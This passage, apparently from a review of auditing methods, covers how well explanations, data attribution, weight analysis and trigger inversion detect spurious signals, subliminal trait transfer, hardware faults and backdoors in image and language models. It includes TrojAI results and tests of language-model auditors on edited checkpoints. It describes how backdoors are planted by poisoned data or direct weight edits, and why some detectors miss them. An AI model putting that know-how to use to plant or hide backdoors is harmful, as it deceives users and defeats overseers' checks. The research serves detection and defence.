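| Tag, hand X-rays | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag, dog breeds | Spurious | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
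| Tag, dog breeds | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Blur, hand X-rays | Spurious | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, dog breeds | Spurious | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

If the auditor knows about the tag and chooses an image that has it, a spurious model's maps highlight the tag, but so do the maps of a normal model that ignores it. On the dog photographs, the two models' maps are almost the same, and with the plain gradient the normal model's maps matched the mask slightly better. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore conclude little from it. The 2020 background experiment lacked this comparison with a normal model.

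The methods largely missed the blurred background, even when the testers knew about it. The blur is a change in texture rather than a distinct object, but it occupies a definite region of the image, as a sky does. A heat map can therefore fail to reveal a defect even when the defect has a clear location.

The comparison on ordinary images is harder to interpret. For the tag on hand X-rays, three of the methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so the maps of spurious and normal models did differ. But an auditor usually has only one model and nothing to compare it with. Even with a second model, the auditor might not be able to tell what caused a difference, because two sound models trained from different starting weights may also produce different maps.

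Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. The user collects images that show the concept, such as hospital tags, and trains a simple classifier to separate the network's activations on these images from its activations on others. The classifier gives a direction in the network's internal representation, and TCAV measures whether moving along it raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the testers checked for them, missed the blur, and was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. But when the testers checked only for legitimate concepts, such as parts of the hand, TCAV's scores did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones.

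One way around this is to have a program propose the concepts by cutting images into segments. When the researchers tried this, the program isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Influence functions had a similar limitation. When the test image contained the signal, a larger share of the top-ranked training images also contained it for spurious models. The auditor still had to choose such a test image and notice what the training images had in common. A standard check counts how many top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. It could mislead, because that number rose in spurious models and made them look better. The team calculated influence on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network, so the result depends on how well it did so. The correlation between the two models' outputs was 0.87.

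Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. Among those who hadn't been told, the median rating of a spurious model was 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. Explanations therefore made people somewhat more doubtful of the model, but seldom enough to reject it.

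To find some defects, an auditor must also happen to choose an input that reveals them. In the film-review example of Idahl and colleagues, a person who picks reviews at random has less than a 3.3 percent chance of drawing one that contains the decoy. A study that shows its participants only faulty cases will therefore overstate how useful an explanation is.

### A classifier in place of the human reader

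Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They asked whether explanations contain any information about a spurious signal, whether or not a person can see it.

They used two collections of computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in one class. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 sound models from different starting weights. They then trained a classifier network on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a spurious model. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

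The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of spurious and sound models, the lowest loss that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

1 − D_JS

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers often fell short of this limit, which made the loss an unreliable estimate, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

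| Shapes | Planted signal | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score is above chance. On 3dshapes, heat maps revealed the defect almost perfectly, even for images that had no planted signal and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

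This result is compatible with that of the 2022 follow-up, because the two teams tested different things. The human participants had to judge a model without having studied examples of spurious and sound ones. The classifier was trained on 140 models labelled spurious or sound, and all the spurious ones had the same planted signal as those in the test. It was given no description of the signal, but it could learn from the labelled examples how that signal affects an explanation. An auditor with one model and an unknown defect has no such examples. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each signal, so the scores don't show whether a classifier trained to detect reliance on stripes could detect reliance on squares. Simple shapes are also much easier to work with than X-rays.

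Cardozo and colleagues expose a weakness in using SSIM as the measure. They compared heat maps of pure noise with the ideal maps for a stripe. The noise maps had an SSIM of 0.965, where a perfect explanation would have 1, but scored 0.51 on the researchers' own measure, which is close to chance. A similarity score like SSIM needs a baseline for the particular images in the test, whereas a classifier's accuracy already has one in the chance level.

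### Finding bad examples in language-model data

Heat maps suit images, but for language models, recent work on data defects has concentrated on ranking training points, now usually called *data attribution*. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, describe finding the training data that most influenced an output as a fundamental open problem. Their method reverses the usual approach by training the model slightly towards and away from a text it has produced and measuring how the loss on each training example changes. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on measures of influence.

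Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested fault-finding more directly in *DATE-LM*. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned language models on the mixture and checked whether attribution methods ranked the unsafe examples first. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe look-alikes, such as a polite refusal of a dangerous request. They compared the rankings with those of safety classifiers, language models trained to recognise harmful text.

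The scores below measure how well each method ranks unsafe examples above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score below 0.01 because unsafe examples are rare.

| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Similarity of activations, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
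| LESS (gradient-based attribution), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| EK-FAC (influence functions), Llama 3.2 1B | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The look-alikes barely affected the classifiers but greatly reduced the scores of the other methods, which failed to distinguish an example's subject from its effect. The best result without look-alikes came from comparing the model's activations on each training example with its activations on known unsafe ones, a method that does not estimate influence. A tool that reads the text may therefore be the better choice for faults that a reader can recognise.

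Attribution can still be useful. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most harmful and retrained the model, it became safer. Attribution also has an advantage when a text's wording doesn't reveal the defect. In another test, the researchers planted false facts by replacing a name with a related but incorrect one, such as Microsoft with Google, which resembles a wrong label in an image collection. They then tried to find the training texts behind a false answer. With Pythia 1B, a small language model, LESS placed 50 percent of the relevant texts among its first 50 results, compared with 31 percent for a standard keyword search. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, the best attribution method and the simple comparison of activations scored almost the same on this measure, at about 63 percent.

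All these methods need examples of the problem, such as unsafe conversations or false answers. They rank the causes of a fault that somebody has already noticed, which is the known-signal case.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some data defects have no visible trace in any training example. In *subliminal learning*, a language model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. The tester instructs one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and has it continue lists of random numbers. A second model, the student, trains on those numbers. The student sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, although cats appear nowhere in its training data. Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several smaller open models.

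Stricter content filtering doesn't solve the problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text, and the researchers kept only faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted it. The paper suggests tracking where data comes from and testing the model that produced it.

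Subliminal learning is also hard to sort by source. Training on different data would prevent it, so it counts as a data defect under the substitution test. But the evidence comes mainly from students that started as the same model as their teacher, and results for other pairs are mixed. The same list of numbers might therefore harm one model and not another. The fault lies in the combination of the data and the student's starting weights.

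Data attribution might help here, because it scores examples by their effect rather than their meaning. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three attribution methods on three open models, with three animals for each. Two compare only the directions of gradients. The third, EK-FAC, also approximates the curvature H in the influence formula. The researchers ranked the number lists, or the individual *tokens* (the short pieces of text a model reads), and trained new students on the highest and lowest tenths of the ranking.

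EK-FAC worked well on Qwen2.5-3B for a preference for dogs, where the top tenth of the tokens produced as strong a preference as the whole dataset. It did worse for elephants on the same model, and the researchers could not explain why. They score each result as the difference between the top and bottom tenths, divided by the full effect of training. For single tokens, EK-FAC's scores ranged from 0.25 to 1.30. For whole lists, none of the methods clearly worked on OLMo-3-7B except with dogs. The two simpler methods had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

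A rival method usually did better on single tokens. It compares teachers that have different favourite animals and picks out the few places where their number lists diverge. But an auditor would need those other teachers and rarely has them. Weckbecker and colleagues calculated the EK-FAC scores from questions answered with the target animal, so an auditor using this method would already have to suspect a preference for dogs.

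Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, remove that requirement by examining changes in the weights instead of the data. They have one teacher produce datasets for several different tasks and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same starting model on each. Every copy learns the skills for its own task, but a trait of the teacher should leave much the same mark on all of them. The method looks for the most consistent change:

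û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, and S describes how much the changes vary between datasets. If S has no cross-terms, the formula divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose four datasets move the weights by 2, 10, 4 and 8 units in a direction that represents a skill. The average is 6 and the variance is 10, which gives 0.6. The same datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 units in the direction of the trait. The average is 1 and the variance is 0.005, which gives 200, so the smaller but steadier change dominates.

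Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using ten tasks and a range of favourite animals. They estimated the trait's direction from nine tasks and applied it to the model trained on the tenth. Removing the right amount of that direction suppressed the preference and left performance on the task intact. To learn what the trait was, they made a much larger change along the same direction, and the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An auditor could therefore discover the preference without having guessed it.

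This is a promising answer to the problem of unknown defects, but the evidence so far covers only animal preferences in one model. The auditor must also be able to obtain varied datasets from the teacher and fine-tune the starting model on each. The calculation always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so someone has to amplify it and judge the result. The method also relies on the trait leaving a similar mark across tasks. Egan and colleagues have not yet tested traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors.

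## Planting defects in a model's weights

The crudest way to plant a weight defect is to erase part of what a network has learned. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues did this to VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection. They replaced the weights of the top layer, which produces the answer, with random starting values, then reset each layer below it in turn, down to the one that receives the pixels. At each stage they compared the network's heat maps with those of the intact version. The procedure comes from the 2018 sanity checks, but here it simulates an accidental reset.

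### Heat maps that ignore the upper layers

Resetting the top layer changes the network's answers, so a map that explains those answers should change too. In the 2018 version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues found that maps changed substantially for the plain gradient and for GradCAM, which locates important regions using one of the network's last layers. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after they reset several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers.

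On VGG-16, six methods produced nearly the same maps whether or not the upper layers were intact: Guided Back-propagation, DeconvNet, DeepTaylor, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). All six pass scores backwards through the network, from the answer to the pixels, using different rules from the ordinary gradient. If a bug reset the top layer, an engineer using one of these methods on a photo of a bird would see nearly the same pixels highlighted as before.

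Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explained why this happens for several of these methods. Under one common rule, each layer shares out its score among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions, and ignores the negative ones. The finished map is then a product of matrices:

r = Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ v

Here v marks the answer to be explained, and each Z describes how one layer shares out its score. None of the entries in these matrices is negative. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form cγᵀ. Multiplying it by any vector v gives

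(cγᵀ)v = c(γᵀv)

The bracketed part on the right is a single number, so the result is always a multiple of c. Researchers rescale heat maps before displaying them, so the number affects the picture only if it is negative, which reverses the picture's sign.

This can happen within three layers. Suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 80 percent of its score to the first unit below and 20 percent to the second, while the second passes on 60 and 40 percent. If all the score starts at the first unit, the split three layers later is 0.752 to 0.248. If it all starts at the second, the split is 0.744 to 0.256, so opposite starting points produce almost the same map.

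Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in real networks by sending pairs of random score vectors backward from the output layer and checking how closely each pair aligned along the way. For nearly all the modified methods, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The maps also changed little with the answer being explained. For a photograph containing a cat and a dog, one form of LRP gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

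DeepLIFT, another method that modifies back-propagation, passed the test. Its rule lets positive and negative scores influence each other, so the matrix argument doesn't apply. When the researchers removed that interaction, the altered DeepLIFT converged like the others, which is good evidence that the lack of interaction causes the convergence.

The proof applies to DeepTaylor and to forms of LRP that pass on only positive scores, but the 2020 paper cites it as if it covered every method that fails. Sixt and colleagues give a separate argument for PatternNet and rely partly on measurements for PatternAttribution. Guided Back-propagation and DeconvNet set negative scores to zero at each layer, which makes the calculation non-linear. Earlier theoretical work suggests that Guided Back-propagation partly reconstructs the input image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions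 through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory that includes Guided Back-propagation and needs milder assumptions.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed that the original experiment also had a bug in its 2018 code, which kept the Guided Back-propagation maps identical even after the early layers had been reset. In fact, the method does respond to the early layers, though it ignores the later ones.

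### How much should a map change?

A map scores well on the test if it changes, even for no good reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is zero on average for unrelated noise. A method that produced random speckles would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradient maps are often noisy, which may explain part of their success.

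A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when the tester resets upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them receive no information about it, so the lake should stay dark on the map however many upper layers are reset. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer in such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained significantly correlated with the original ones, so the maps from before and after the reset should be somewhat similar.

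Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, blurring the regions that a map marks as important and measuring how far the network's score falls. Guided Back-propagation and several forms of LRP did considerably better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. This result can be consistent with the reset test because the two tests measure different things. Sixt and colleagues note that ImageNet photographs usually contain one class of object. A method that highlights the most prominent object will then find the right region without any information from the upper layers.

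The choice of task matters too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Back-propagation passed. But the test compared its maps for a trained network with those for a fully random one, which also differs in the lower layers. Guided Back-propagation could therefore have passed even if it is insensitive to the upper layers.

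The bigger problem for auditing is that nobody needs a heat map to find this defect. A 1,000-class classifier with a random top layer will label only about one photograph in a thousand correctly. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that such a bug shows up in accuracy, and say they wanted to test whether attributions can be used to distinguish networks with different parameters. In their 54-person user study, participants firmly rejected a model with a reset top layer because of its wrong labels, and rarely because of its heat maps.

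### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into interpretable features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on their activations. They then rated the features with a common quality score, which measures how well a language model's written description of a feature predicts where that feature is active.

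In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. A random network still passes on patterns from the text, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. The autoencoder's output did contain evidence of the damage, but the usual score didn't reflect it. Heap and colleagues counted how many distinct tokens activated each feature and found that features became less tied to single tokens in higher layers in trained models, but not in random ones.

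### Hardware faults during training

Realistic accidents can be much harder to notice than a reset. Chips occasionally return a wrong result without raising an error, for example because a part has aged or was made with a flaw. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that it disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and that Meta counted six incidents in a 54-day run. A wrong result can feed into the next weight update, so any fault it causes is a weight defect, as with a frozen layer.

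The damage depends on which bit is wrong. Computers store numbers in a kind of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. If the exponent bits are numbered from zero, starting with the lowest, a fault that changes bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ. An error in bit 0 doubles the number, one in bit 3 multiplies it by 256, and one in bit 6 multiplies it by about 18 quintillion. A change from 1 to 0 divides by the same amount.

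Altenbernd and colleagues planted such faults by flipping bits inside the matrix multiplications of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most training. They trained a model with 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps and injected faults in about a tenth of them, far more often than faults occur in practice. They compared each run with a fault-free run that used the same random seed, so any difference in the weights came from the faults. Only flips in the exponent bits measurably affected the loss, and the final loss stayed close to normal for most of the bit positions they then examined. The weights diverged from those of the fault-free run in every case. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports the same pattern on machines with real faults, where the loss remained similar while the weights drifted towards a different solution.

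Drift in the weights is a defect only if it makes the model behave worse, since a change of random seed also leads to different weights. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for faults with lasting effects. They corrupted one part of a small language model at a time, in 1 percent of training steps, and recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end.

The two measures ranked the faults differently. In the forward pass, where the model computes its predictions, faults in most components caused a large rise in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the *queries* and *keys*, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to, raised the loss only modestly at first but did the most persistent damage. A later step in the calculation squashes extreme values, so the activations look normal, but the model has attended to the wrong words and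 learns from the result. A developer who watches the loss for sudden jumps could therefore miss the faults that do the most lasting damage.

Even a small change in final loss can count as "lasting" damage here. Xia and colleagues measured damage in multiples of 0.000456, the largest difference in final loss between repeated fault-free runs of one model. A fault can change the loss by more than that without noticeably affecting the text the model writes.

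Both teams propose repeating part of the calculation as a remedy. Altenbernd and colleagues look for suspicious updates to the weights and redo the latest training step when they find one. This reduced the harm in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice, compare short fingerprints of the results, and use checks that need less computation elsewhere. On two models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, this kept training close to a fault-free run, even with faults dense enough to make unprotected training fail. It increased running time by 1.65 to 6.76 percent.

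These checks work only during training. Someone who receives the finished model has no defect-free version to compare it with, and unusual weights may have causes other than a planted defect.

### Frozen layers and faulty conversion

The 2020 paper lists a layer accidentally frozen in training as another weight defect, but its experiments don't include one. Developers who suspect this defect can compare the layer's weights before and after training, since a frozen layer will not have changed. Without the starting weights, they would have to notice the effect on performance, which may be small.

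Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, provide some evidence of this, although they were studying something else. A sparse autoencoder is itself a small network, whose encoder finds features and whose decoder rebuilds the activations from them. The researchers trained versions in which one part stayed at its random starting values or could change only slightly. These versions scored up to 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.79 against 0.85 for the accuracy of the rebuilt activations. On a test of editing the model through its features, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

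Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The experiment also suggests that the rest of a network can compensate for a part that hardly learns. An autoencoder is much simpler than an image classifier or a language model, so those might lose more performance.

Other accidents happen after training. To save memory, developers often *quantise* a model, which means rounding its weights to a limited set of values. They may also convert the file for use with different software. A mistake in either step, such as the wrong scale factor for one layer, would damage a model that had trained well.

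In this case the developers do have a sound original, so they can run both versions on the same inputs. Comparing the weights is less helpful after quantisation, because correct rounding changes most of them too. Even a correct conversion changes the outputs slightly, so the developers need to know how large that change is before they can recognise a faulty conversion.

### Detecting edited checkpoints

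Someone with access to a model's file can also deliberately change its weights. Research on model editing treats certain layers of a language model as a store of keys and values. A key might represent the Eiffel Tower, and the corresponding value its location. An edit changes one such association, ideally without changing the model's other answers.

Direct edits can change far fewer parameters than training does. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) found that direct edits to a small language model changed at most 0.11 percent of its parameters, while fine-tuning changed at least 69 percent. Detectors built for poisoned training can miss a direct edit, because some of them search for poisoned examples and a direct edit uses none.

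A company that has the developer's original file can compare it with the copy it received. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case, where the auditor has no original. They collected 114 *checkpoints*, or saved copies of a model's weights, with a backdoor edited in, and 103 unedited public ones. The edited checkpoints were all variants of three base models.

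The first auditors were two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each received one checkpoint at a time and had up to two hours to inspect its weights and run it. Neither had any information about the trigger, the planted behaviour or the location of the edit. Each could answer that the checkpoint was edited, clean or undetermined. The table counts failed audits as "no decision".

| Auditor | Actual state | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
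|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited (114) | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean (103) | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited (114) | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean (103) | 2 | 96 | 5 |

If only "edited" verdicts count as alarms, Astra caught 73 percent of the edited checkpoints with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and Opus caught 56 percent with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. An alarm from either was strong evidence of an edit in this test. Opus's "clean" verdicts were much weaker evidence, since about a third of them were for edited checkpoints. Astra never gave a "clean" verdict. Each auditor examined each checkpoint only once, so the results don't show how consistent its verdicts would be.

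Zeng and colleagues then built a cheaper detector from five measurements of the weights in one layer. Two came from studying how a language model had identified edited checkpoints, and they look for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small compared with the rest of the layer. The other three look for traces that this kind of edit was expected to leave:

- two sets of a neuron's incoming weights point in nearly the same direction;
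- its outgoing weights favour a particular token;
- its outgoing weights are unusually large.

The researchers fitted a simple classifier to 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. With only the first two measurements, it caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints but flagged 10 of 31 clean ones. With only the other three, it caught 28 edited checkpoints and flagged 3 clean ones. With all five, it caught 32 edited checkpoints (91 percent) and flagged 3 clean ones (10 percent).

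This result is promising for a method that doesn't need the original file, especially since Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis is much less effective on large models. But 31 clean checkpoints are too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely; it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 percent. At 10 percent, a website that screened 1,000 sound models would wrongly flag about 100.

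The classifier was also trained on the same kind of edits, made to the same base models, as it was tested on. Zeng and colleagues say it still needs testing on other families of edits. The language-model auditors received no such training examples, so their lower catch rates may better indicate how well an auditor could detect an unfamiliar edit.

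## Testing backdoor detectors

The longest-running test of audit tools on planted defects is Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), a backdoor detection programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity announced in 2019 and began in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and a separate evaluation team built models to test them on. In the final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues count 19,264 trained models, about half of which contained a backdoor. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

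Most of these backdoors were data defects. In the image rounds, the evaluation team typically added a trigger, such as a coloured polygon, to some training images, changed their labels and trained a network on the result. Apart from some limited exploration, the programme excluded detectors that search a training set for poisoned examples, because auditors seldom have access to it. The detectors had to find a fault in the data by examining the trained network. TrojAI therefore provides no evidence on whether influence functions, or other ways of ranking training examples, would have found the same faults more easily.

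### How TrojAI scored detectors

Each round covered one task, such as recognising traffic signs or answering questions about a text. For the image round of February 2021, the evaluation team published 1,007 models and disclosed which had backdoors. It withheld a test set and a holdout set of 288 models each. Research teams submitted their detectors as packaged programs, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on machines without internet access. The developers never saw the test models, so they couldn't identify the backdoored ones by hand.

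They could, however, submit a new version about every twelve hours and gradually tune their detector to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set was meant to reveal such tuning. In later rounds the evaluation team published fewer models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage methods that didn't rely on many examples.

False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained network that keeps mistaking one category for another can look backdoored, and a sound network can fail on an image deliberately altered to fool it. The evaluation team tried to limit both problems by training models that were accurate and resisted these alterations. It left another 28,235 models out of the rounds because they were not accurate enough or were not needed.

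For each model, a detector returned a probability p that the model had a backdoor. TrojAI first scored these answers by *cross-entropy*:

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better. A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.69, and the early rounds set a target of half that. Confident mistakes are expensive. If the model is clean, an answer of 0.9 costs 2.3, an answer of 0.99 costs 4.6, and an answer of 1 has an infinite cost. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, which improved the score without making the detectors any better at telling models apart.

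The programme later switched to *ROC-AUC*. A ROC curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under the curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

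A detector can score very differently on the two measures. In the August 2020 image round, one detector had an AUC of 0.71, well above chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times as bad as answering 0.5 every time.

AUC also has a practical drawback, because it averages over thresholds that nobody using a detector would choose. A detector with an AUC of 0.92, which was typical of the better entries, would catch about 63 percent of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and only about 37 percent at a rate of 1 percent. These figures assume that the detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width.

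### Weight analysis

Weight analysis usually starts with a collection of models, each known to be clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, the developer calculates statistics such as the mean, the largest and smallest weight, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier to separate clean from backdoored models using these statistics. To audit a new model, one calculates the same statistics and runs the classifier on them.

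One of the TrojAI teams found a simpler sign for triggers that send any input to the same class. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class. Normally a class accepts only a narrow range of features, but the backdoor's target class must accept the features of every kind of image as long as the trigger is present. Large positive weights therefore tend to build up in its row. The team added up each row and applied Dixon's Q-test, which looks for a single outlier:

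Q = (gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour) / (range of all values)

If five rows add up to 2, 3, 3, 4 and 12, then Q is 8/10, or 0.8, and the fifth class looks suspicious. How much the sums vary in networks without backdoors depends on the architecture and the dataset, so a collection of known models still helps to set the threshold.

A third approach uses the individual weights. The developer subtracts the weights of a reference model, picks out the 1,000 or so weights that best separate clean from backdoored models, and fits a logistic regression to them. This works only if the weight at a given position in the file has the same role in every model.

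### Trigger inversion

For images, the basic form of trigger inversion looks for a mask m, which marks where a patch goes, and a pattern t to put there. It picks a class c that might be the attacker's target and minimises

L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), c) + λ‖m‖

over a set of clean images x. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term becomes smaller as the network assigns more of the patched images to class c, and the second term penalises large patches. The auditor repeats the search for every class. Turning any picture into a stop sign should take a large patch in a sound network, but a small one will do if the network has learned a trigger for that class. A class with a much smaller patch than the others is therefore suspicious.

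The search is slow because it has to cover so many classes. K-Arm, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, keeps returning to the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors are even harder to scan because one image contains many boxes that a trigger might affect. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN reduced the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the boxes that responded most in the first steps.

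Backdoor detectors can raise false alarms because some small patches that flip the answer of a network with no backdoor are strong natural features of another class. To reduce these false alarms, a method called Ex-Ray identifies which internal features normally distinguish the two classes. If the patch changes mostly the same features, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. This improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

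A search for triggers in text can't change words in small steps, as it can with pixels. PICCOLO therefore represents an unknown word as a mixture of the whole vocabulary and adjusts the proportions. The mixture rarely settles on the exact trigger, so PICCOLO also checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. On 3,839 models from three text rounds and two other recent attacks, its AUC was around 0.9.

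### Results by round

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach. A dash means that they list no comparable result.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, four rounds, June 2020 to February 2021 | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| Text, four rounds, March to September 2021 | 0.92–0.95 | – |
| Text, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
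| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | – | 0.97 |

Trigger inversion looks the more consistent of the two, but the report describes its scores as coming from rounds where the approach worked acceptably, so failures may be missing. The same list includes near-perfect scores for a detector used on reinforcement-learning agents. That detector measures how strongly each part of a clean observation affects the agent's choice of action. Its developers say it doesn't explicitly invert a trigger, so the table omits its scores.

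Weight analysis took far less computing time. One team's detector needed 540 seconds to evaluate all the models in a malware round. It took more than 34 hours on the February 2023 object-detection models because it calculated many more statistics, and it still reached only 0.75.

### Models with and without a known original

According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis worked well on models fine-tuned from an existing network, while trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch. The weights of fine-tuned copies stay close to the original network's, so an auditor can subtract the original weights and look for odd changes. Networks trained from different random starting weights differ almost everywhere, and those differences can hide a backdoor's traces.

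Part of the difficulty is that a network's internal units have no fixed order. If two units in a hidden layer swap places, along with their connections, the network computes the same function, but its weights are stored in different positions. Two networks trained from scratch may learn the same feature in unit 3 of one and unit 70 of the other, so comparing them weight by weight makes little sense. Fine-tuned copies, however, mostly keep the order of the original.

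One of the teams tested this by sorting the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. Sorting removes the effect of the weights' order, but it also discards each weight's position. The first four rows below show models that began from random weights, and the last three show TrojAI models, most of which began from pre-trained networks.

| Network and images | AUC, original order | AUC, sorted |
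|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
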